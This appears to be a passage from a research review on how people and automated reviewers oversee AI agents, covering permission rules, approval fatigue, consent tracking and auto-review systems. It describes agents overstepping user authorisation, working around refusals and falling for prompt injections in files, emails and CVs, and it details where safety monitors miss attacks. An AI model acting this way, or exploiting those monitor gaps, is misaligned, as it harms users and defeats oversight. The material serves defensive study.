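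Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether such rules protect people who don't work in software. The analysis included 113 participants, who supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls *overreach*, went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

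One group approved or denied every action. In another, an automated reviewer let eight actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The last group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

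| | Approval of each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach prompts that users approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The group with rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the necessary actions.

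The rules also saved less effort than the prompt counts suggest. Participants who wrote rules saw about seven fewer prompts than those who approved everything, but the rules removed only about two of them. The other five were for actions that fell outside the four categories and ran automatically whatever the rules were, out of 18 actions in total. The total time, including writing the rules, was 13 seconds shorter, with an interval from 46 seconds shorter to 21 seconds longer. Yan expects the savings to grow over time, since users write their rules only once.

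Most participants left the decisions for later. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went through, participants approved 133 when prompted, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15.

Choosing "ask" was often sensible. The spending category covered both the airport ride the user had requested and the lounge pass they hadn't, so a "never" rule would have blocked both and an "allow" rule would have allowed both. A user who wanted only the ride needed a narrower rule, such as one that allowed transport up to a fixed price. The experiment tested coarse rules, and more specific ones might work better. Even so, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" for private information, although none of the day's tasks required access to it.

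It's less clear why people with rules approved more of the overreach they saw. Participants who object strongly to something may choose "never" and get no prompts about it, which raises the approval rate among the remaining prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, because the group blocked less overreach even counting automatic blocks. Perhaps people became less careful after writing rules, but the experiment didn't test that.

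Overreach also isn't always harmful. The action approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. But the rules group had the highest approval rate for all seven actions. It approved 59% of prompts to permanently delete an old work timesheet, compared with 35% in the group asked to approve each action.

The final comparison also wasn't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra participants only for the rules group. The automated reviewer had sent every case of overreach to the user, so the 54% in the table reflects the participants' decisions and doesn't measure how much overreach a reviewer would stop alone.

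A real system must also match each action to the right category. Yan built a classifier that did this using descriptions of software tools, and simulated "never" rules for each type of action. The classifier missed 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Participants in the experiment didn't face these errors because Yan had assigned the categories by hand. Classification would probably be harder for a browser agent, since a web button has no tool description.

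### When permitted actions add up to a forbidden result

Permissions that are reasonable separately can be harmful together. Suppose a user always allows an agent to read files on a storage site and to send mail to colleagues. The agent can then send a colleague a confidential file without breaking either rule. Likewise, a user who approves five separate $40 orders may not notice that the total has passed their $150 budget.

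*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with another invoice task. The user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. A prompt injection in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent may send files, and the file's name looks normal, but sending it would break the user's instruction to share only the totals.

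The researchers call this a *cumulative violation*, because people can recognise it only by connecting the proposed action to earlier ones. A payment to a forbidden recipient is a *local violation*, because the prompt contains everything the user needs to reject it.

Their solution, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, records what the agent does and traces where each file came from. If A(x) is the set of sources behind file x, then a new file z made from inputs x₁ to xₖ inherits all their sources:

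A(z) ⊇ A(x₁) ∪ A(x₂) ∪ … ∪ A(xₖ)

As a precaution, the rule keeps a source on the list even if the agent copied nothing from it. Before a consequential action, a monitor compares the likely effect with the user's instructions and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown, which means that the record is incomplete.

The approval prompt quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. It also says that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, so sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events behind that statement. The prompt doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to decide.

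Hossain and colleagues tested the prompt on 80 volunteers, with 20 people using each of four interfaces. Each participant made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for 960 decisions in total.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
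| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two interfaces contained the same facts, but the new prompt organised them around the consequence. After adjustment, the new prompt did 7.9 percentage points better, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The evidence is much stronger for showing the relevant history than for arranging it this way.

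The consequence prompt took users 17 seconds longer than the short description, which costs 14 cents at $30 an hour. If 2% of requests were unsafe, the extra time would be worthwhile when a violation cost more than about $23, ignoring the legitimate requests that users wrongly refused. This estimate assumes that people would be equally alert outside the experiment, but half of the requests in the study were unsafe, and users who rarely see an unsafe request may stop reading the prompt.

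The consequence prompt didn't help with the most complicated cases, in which a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the prompt. The prompt's single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

The prompts in the user study contained correct information, but a real monitor has to find the violation first. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and classified six as unknown. When the monitor could block actions automatically, the number of runs in which one agent carried out unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 of 120 attacked runs, and the number of harmless runs it completed fell from 104 to 100 of 120. The monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations with its full record of earlier events, but only 16 without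 it.

Browser agents make that record harder to keep. An agent can read the raw rows on one page and type them into an email on another without creating a file, so the monitor has no file operation to trace. The monitor could assume that anything the agent writes may contain anything it has read, but then it would also flag an email that contained only the totals.

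## How well people judge what they are asked to approve

An approval prompt only helps if the user can recognise a bad action and is still paying attention when one comes up. Browsers and phones have long relied on users in the same way, through warnings about unsafe sites and requests for access to personal data. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on these older prompts. Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and had limited understanding of them. People who saw security warnings repeatedly noticed them less, an effect known as *habituation*. But the way a warning was presented also changed how people responded, so designers can reduce inattention.

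An agent's actions are harder for users to judge than a phone app's permission requests. An app asks for a fixed kind of access, such as the user's location, but an agent chooses its actions as it works, so the user has to judge what each action would do and whether it fits the task.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people judge the commands they are asked to approve. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. They answered permission prompts while working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had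 changed.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
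| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, or about 5%. If both had checked every command, they would have blocked 89.6% of the commands that should have been blocked, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. A user who has to approve everything is therefore unlikely to catch what an automated reviewer misses.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start, which would explain some of the decline.

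If people catch 13.6% of errors, asking them to approve the $100 payment in the earlier example is no longer worthwhile. The payment has a 2% chance of error, so asking saves 27 cents on average but costs 50 cents.

### What approval rates can show

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weak evidence that many users click without reading, although Anthropic interprets it that way and may be right. If one request in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests, and someone who never read a prompt would approve 100%. An approval rate therefore doesn't show how carefully people review prompts unless it is known which requests were harmful. The experiment provides better evidence because the researchers planted the harmful command themselves.

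Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they evidently read many of the plans. But the two rates don't measure the same thing, because a user may reject a safe plan to ask for another method or an extra step. Nobody inserted dangerous plans to measure how often users would catch them.

Users' settings are clearer evidence that people find the prompts burdensome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. About 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

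### Objections to the experiment

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the results while announcing that automated review would become the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that automated review is better than constant approval. He also notes that the reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. The tester experiment needs independent confirmation too. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the reviewer or the testers blocked, even though a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

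The testers also weren't risking their own files, and people may read more carefully when they are. Anthropic has some evidence from real work, taken from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This makes it less likely that the testers did poorly only because the setting was artificial. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

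The biggest question for browser agents is whether results from coding agents apply to them. Anyone can understand "Pay $480 to this vendor", while a shell command can be hard to read even for a professional. But a browser prompt may leave out an essential detail, such as the recipient's full address. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most of its Claude apps on several plans, but its published data still covered only Claude Code.

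People did much better in two experiments described earlier. Yan's participants blocked 60% of overreach when they approved each action, and Hossain and colleagues' participants rejected between 45% and 76% of unsafe requests, depending on the prompt. But bad requests were common in both experiments, making up 7 of 18 requests in Yan's and half in Hossain's. Anthropic's testers had one bad request in a whole session, which is closer to ordinary use and gave them less reason to stay alert. The studies also used different kinds of harm, so rarity is probably only part of the explanation.

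The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many errors a browser user would catch. The decline over a long session is more likely to carry over to browser use, because it fits the older research on habituation and doesn't depend on code being hard to read.

### Checking an agent's finished work

Many users of browser agents don't watch each action and instead review the result later. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this review with Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that lets users edit the agent's plan. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

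Participants in the first study ran three tasks at once. The user and agent together got the result wrong in one of nine attempts to add a pizza to a cart, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out whether an aquarium pass would save a family money. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which changes the price. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items when the cart held only two.

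Participants complained that the record of the agent's steps was long and repetitive, so the researchers made three shorter summaries by hand and asked people to judge finished answers. The first summary was a flowchart of the agent's main actions in order. The second, the citation version, was a written explanation linked to screenshots. The third was a specification, which listed what a correct answer required and any assumptions the agent had made.

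| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. But the participants' explanations suggest that the summaries mattered too. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart emphasised the process most. An agent can follow sensible steps and still read the wrong number off a page.

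In the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full record and compared this version with the original display. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each version, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the browser freely and had about five minutes per answer.

When participants correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new version and 271 with the old. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new version and 73% with the old, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with both versions, and that the gain came entirely from no longer rejecting correct ones. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new version, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6 with the old. The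 researchers suspect this was caused by the green check marks next to each requirement, which reflected the agent's own account and could be wrong.

The study had so few participants that all of these effects are uncertain. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for overconfidence barely excludes it. Still, the participants were technology workers who knew their job was to find errors and had several minutes for each answer, and they missed nearly half of them.

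### Feeling careful and being careful

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined more closely where checking goes wrong by asking 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail. In the last two, it had a *silent defect*, meaning the code passed the tests but broke a written requirement. The instructions included a warning that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

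In one task, which resembles the invoice example, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. A participant who tried a charge followed by an equal refund would see a nonzero balance where there should have been zero.

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round of three tasks. They then saw how their solutions had done, and fixed 51% in the second round. They had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the defects they missed. Better programmers caught more defects, but frequent users of AI agents did no better than others.

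The researchers traced how far participants got in each of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Almost everyone checked something, but the largest drop-off was between making any check and making a relevant one. Many reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five tasks, participants saw the evidence but misread it. In the second round, participants checked about as often, but their checks were more relevant.

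A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the effect may be much smaller than it looks. If it is real, occasional failures won't keep users alert, because users relax again after a single success.

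Participants also wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. These signals did not reveal inattention, so a product could not have used them to decide when to rely on a user's approval. Heart and breathing measures did not differ reliably between defects that people fixed and those they missed. Some eye movements differed on average, but the differences mostly disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures. Adding an eye tracker to OpenAI's watch mode therefore probably wouldn't have shown whether the user was paying attention. Time was a better guide. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

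These results come from short coding tasks with planted defects. Some defects were much harder to find than others, with fix rates ranging from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so the exact rates are a poor guide to browser use. But a browser user can make the same mistake, such as checking that the invoice total adds up without checking that the invoices are from the right month.

### Pages and agents that mislead

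The errors discussed so far were unintentional, but many websites also use *dark patterns*, designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to accept advertising. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how agents and people handle 16 kinds of dark pattern. They first tested six agents, including OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent, then compared the best-performing agent alone, people alone, and people supervising that agent. The supervisors could watch the agent work, override it and hand control back, much as in Operator's watch mode.

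The agents often failed to recognise dark patterns, and when they did recognise them, they tended to finish the task anyway. One agent, running on GPT-4o, was supposed to subscribe to a content creator. It took a trick question to mean that it had to accept personalised advertising, and agreed without asking the user. People working alone fell for dark patterns for different reasons, mainly habit and mental shortcuts.

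Supervision helped people and agents avoid more of the dark patterns, but not all of them. Tang and colleagues found that supervisors' attention narrowed and their mental workload rose. Someone following the agent's pointer can easily overlook a ticked box elsewhere on the page. Newer agents may resist manipulation better than the old ones in this study, but supervisors' attention will still be limited.

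An attacker who takes control of the agent is harder to notice, because the user hears about the task from the compromised agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic jobs to do with an agent's help, across nine scenarios that included hiring, healthcare and travel planning. Each scenario contained an attack, such as a hidden note in a CV that could bias the agent's choice of candidate, or a malicious email that could make it leak data and delete the evidence. The instructions focused on completing the job and gave no hint of a security test.

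Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, and 2.7% correctly identified it, although 75.3% were confident beforehand that they could spot risks from AI. Technical experts sometimes did worse than others, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to the content. Habitually sceptical participants noticed more attacks.

These figures measure whether people become suspicious without being told to look, which is a harder test than judging a prompt about one action. Still, they suggest that a designer shouldn't rely on the user to notice a prompt injection from the agent's reports. Li and colleagues also found that security warnings often increased trust, because people took them as a sign of openness. The effective warnings interrupted the task and let people verify the facts quickly.

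### Why people stop reading

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about what they do with permission requests, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time.

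Salerno and colleagues relied on volunteers and self-reports, and the other studies suggest that people overrate how careful they are. The reasons participants gave are more useful than the percentages. Some got too many requests to read them all. Others were in a hurry or had learned that the next request would probably look like the last. One said that prompts defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

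Most respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected ones (63.6%), so this isn't simply laziness. Such selective attention makes sense if the prompt makes the risk obvious, but it fails when a dangerous action looks routine.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found many such cases among 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

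A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks like an ordinary installation step, but the script can contain anything. In another case, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt showed a long line of shell code that included an error check, the replacement and a search. Reading it more carefully would have helped only a user who understood shell code, and even that user would have found it easier to check the one line of the file that was about to change.

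Public reports can't show how often prompts fail, because people rarely post about the ones that worked. Users also contributed to fewer of the reported problems than the model's own mistakes, which were a factor in 168 reports, or failures in the surrounding software, which were a factor in 218. But the reports help explain how fatigue and poor prompts reinforce each other. If prompts rarely contain useful information, users lose little by ignoring most of them, but may then miss one that matters.

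### What makes review work better

The simplest improvement is to ask for approval less often. In Anthropic's experiment, testers were more than three times as likely to catch a dangerous command early in a session as after 50 prompts. If that gap comes mainly from fatigue, removing trivial prompts would make the remaining ones more effective. None of these studies tested this directly by giving one group fewer prompts than another and planting the same dangerous action in both groups' sessions.

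Prompts should also *show the action's effects*. For the invoice email, that means the full address, the total and the name of each attachment. Hossain and colleagues' experiment supports this, but adding information can backfire. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skipped the agent's written reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of it. The user needs the few facts that would change the decision, including anything the agent guessed or couldn't find.

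Users don't have to judge an action in advance if they can undo it. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the damage was recoverable, 40% involved permanent loss. Their remedy is YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It also saves a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what changed and reverse it. Because a leak can't be undone, YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent reads something sensitive.

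Zhong and colleagues tried YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it treated the changes as part of the job, but YoloFS still held them for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as without YoloFS and needed less input from the user. The design replaces many small decisions with one review at the end, so it depends on how well the user reads the changes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants missed nearly half of the wrong answers at that stage.

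A browser agent can hold back some of its work in the same way, by leaving an email in drafts or goods in a cart. It can't take a snapshot of someone else's website, so it still needs to ask before making a payment or sending a message.

*Plans* are worth showing because people evidently engage with them and see them before any work is done. A plan is also a natural place to state assumptions. If the agent in the aquarium task had written "I'll assume you don't live in Washington", the family could have corrected it in a few seconds. Several participants in that study asked for more questions of this kind, and two wanted them grouped into a single interruption.

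Finally, users need a useful way to say no. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from Codex, saw it carry on by another route, and couldn't tell whether the new route complied with the refusal. An agent that can't open a password file may reasonably look for a way to do without it, or may look for the password somewhere else. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should let users distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out the whole approach. Without that choice, even a user who reads the prompt and makes the right decision may not prevent the harm.

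## Automated review in place of the user's approval

Because users approve so many bad actions, several companies now use an automated reviewer to allow or block each action an agent proposes. This takes almost none of the user's attention, so its value depends mainly on how many bad actions it catches and how often it blocks harmless ones. The most detailed public account is of *auto mode* in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

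### One action through auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some on the user's computer and others on a server shared with colleagues. Claude lists the branches on the server, picks those whose names match a pattern, and proposes to delete them all.

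*Fixed rules* first allow tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files or searching text, and ordinary edits inside the project folder. They also allow actions covered by narrow permissions that the user has set, such as one for running a code formatter. Auto mode sets aside broader permissions, such as one to run anything in Python, because they would let the most damaging commands skip review. No fixed rule allows the deletion, so it goes to the reviewer, a classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time.

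The reviewer starts with a *fast filter*, which answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. Claude goes ahead if the filter allows the action. If not, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. This *slower judgement* compares the action with more than twenty block rules, then with a list of exceptions, then with what the user asked for. The block rules cover actions such as irreversible deletion, sending internal data elsewhere, weakening security and interfering with other people's work.

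The reviewer should block the deletion because it is irreversible and the request was vague. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The reviewer is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

The run continues after a block. Claude receives the reason, along with an instruction to look for a safer method and not to work around the decision. It could delete only the local branches, for example, or ask the user which ones to remove. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode returns to manual approval. If Claude is running as a background job with nobody to ask, the process ends.

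### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files, web pages and command results that the agent has read.

Hiding the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer to allow an action, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. Hiding what the agent has read protects the reviewer from prompt injection. If a file tells Claude to send the user's secret keys to an outside address, the reviewer doesn't see that instruction, only an attempt to send the keys to an address the user never mentioned, which is enough reason to block it.

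In Anthropic's other tests, the reviewer was worse at catching overeager actions when it also saw the agent's explanations and the material the agent had read. It missed the fewest when it couldn't see the user's messages, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the reviewer can't check facts that appear only in the hidden material. If Claude tries to cancel a job that the user didn't name, the reviewer can't tell whether Claude looked up the job number or made it up. In the invoice task, the reviewer would see the address on the email but not the autocomplete list it came from, so it might not be able to tell that the address was wrong.

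Auto mode also has a separate scanner that checks files, web pages and other results for signs of prompt injection before Claude reads them. If it finds any, it adds a warning but still passes the material on. To succeed, an attack therefore has to mislead Claude despite any warning and get it to attempt an action that looks legitimate to a reviewer that hasn't seen the attack.

### Few false alarms but many misses

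Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| What Anthropic measured | Fast filter alone | With the slower judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

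A reviewer can have a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17% because the first is a percentage of safe actions and the second is a percentage of dangerous ones. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The reviewer would block about 40 of the 9,990 safe actions and miss about two of the dangerous ones, so about five in six of its blocks would be false alarms. It would be right about 99.6% of all actions, but because nearly all of them are safe, that figure measures almost nothing about how well it catches dangerous ones.

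The slower judgement reduces false alarms but increases misses. It reviews only actions that the fast filter has flagged, so it can't catch a dangerous action that the filter allowed. In Anthropic's tests, it cleared about 95% of the ordinary actions that the filter had flagged, but also about 11% of the flagged overeager ones.

In the example with 10,000 actions, using the fast filter alone would stop one more dangerous action but produce about 810 more false alarms. It would also make long tasks impractical. In a task with 318 actions, the filter would raise about 27 false alarms at the measured rate, enough to trigger the return to manual approval. Adding the slower judgement would reduce that to about one.

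The 17% figure represents about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate for similar actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee rejected or someone flagged later, so it can't show how the reviewer handles dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

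The limit of three consecutive blocks doesn't fully solve this. If an agent kept proposing different dangerous actions and the reviewer had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, there would be a 43% chance that at least one got through before auto mode returned to manual approval.

### Requests with unclear limits

In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026), Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode on cases where it is especially hard to tell what the user has authorised. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, consists of 128 requests for routine technical work, such as cancelling jobs or restarting services. The user's purpose is clear, but the request may not specify which items the agent should change or how much risk is acceptable. They placed items that the agent was allowed to change beside similar ones that it wasn't.

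Claude took or attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode missed 81% of those 142 (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). Among the actions the classifier evaluated, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

Ji and colleagues say that these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the benchmark was a stress test. It used simulated environments, one Claude model and one run per request, and Anthropic has since changed the reviewer. The 81% is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. But the results support Anthropic's finding that the reviewer has difficulty determining what the user has agreed to.

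When an action could do more damage, the reviewer's miss rate on the benchmark fell from 88% to 75%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%. Ji and colleagues suggest that the system could ask the user to confirm high-risk actions instead of blocking them. This would help with a request like "cancel the subscriptions I don't use", because the user can say in seconds which ones those are, while a reviewer would have to guess.

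### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, say they used a separate agent as the reviewer because the agent doing the work is under pressure to finish it and may treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should go ahead.

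Codex works without approval inside a sandbox, and Auto-review reviews its requests to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the seven denied cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

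Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had also approved. This measures agreement with users, who may not have read the requests carefully. On artificial tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks designed to steal secrets, upload data or run an attacker's code. The prompt-injection figure falls to 90.2% if it includes attacks that delete or alter data, though OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the actions Auto-review allowed weren't serious.

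OpenAI's Auto-review has access to more information than Anthropic's reviewer does. According to its documentation, *Auto-review*, it can read the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up itself, as long as it doesn't change anything. It could therefore check where a job number came from, but text from a malicious page might also reach it. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and say it shouldn't be treated as a guarantee.

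For browser tasks, Auto-review can decide whether Codex may open a new site. Codex must still ask the user before using a desktop app through Computer Use. The current version interrupts the agent's work after Auto-review denies three requests in a row, or ten of the last fifty it reviewed.

### A prompt-injection test that included browser tasks

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection and published the results in August 2026. Trajectory Labs used 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud. Some tasks gave the agent text, while others required it to operate a browser through screenshots.

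| Product and permission mode | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% for each |
| Claude Code, approvals bypassed | Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

The zeros are weaker evidence for auto mode than they appear, because Claude resisted almost every attack even with approvals bypassed, which left the reviewer almost nothing to catch. The Codex results are clearer evidence that automated review helps, because Auto-review reduced successful attacks by about two-thirds. GPT-5.6 Sol still did worse with a reviewer than the Claude models did without one, which suggests that the choice of model can matter more than the reviewer.

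The ten runs of each scenario were also not independent. Counting each scenario once, zero successes in 72 is still compatible with a success rate of about 4% across similar scenarios. An attacker who could study and adapt to the current system might succeed more often. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

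The main limitation for browser users is that Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same browser connection, which it had built itself, and did not test the safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own Chrome extensions. The results could therefore make either extension look more or less vulnerable than it is.

Willison, who had asked for more independent evidence, wrote that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved prompt injection for Claude. A test that Anthropic commissioned is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the problem is solved.

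### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model that Google designed specifically to review a browser agent's actions. Each time the main model proposes an action, the critic checks whether it serves the user's stated goal. If it doesn't, the critic vetoes it and gives the main model feedback so that it can try something else. After repeated failures, the agent can return control to the user.

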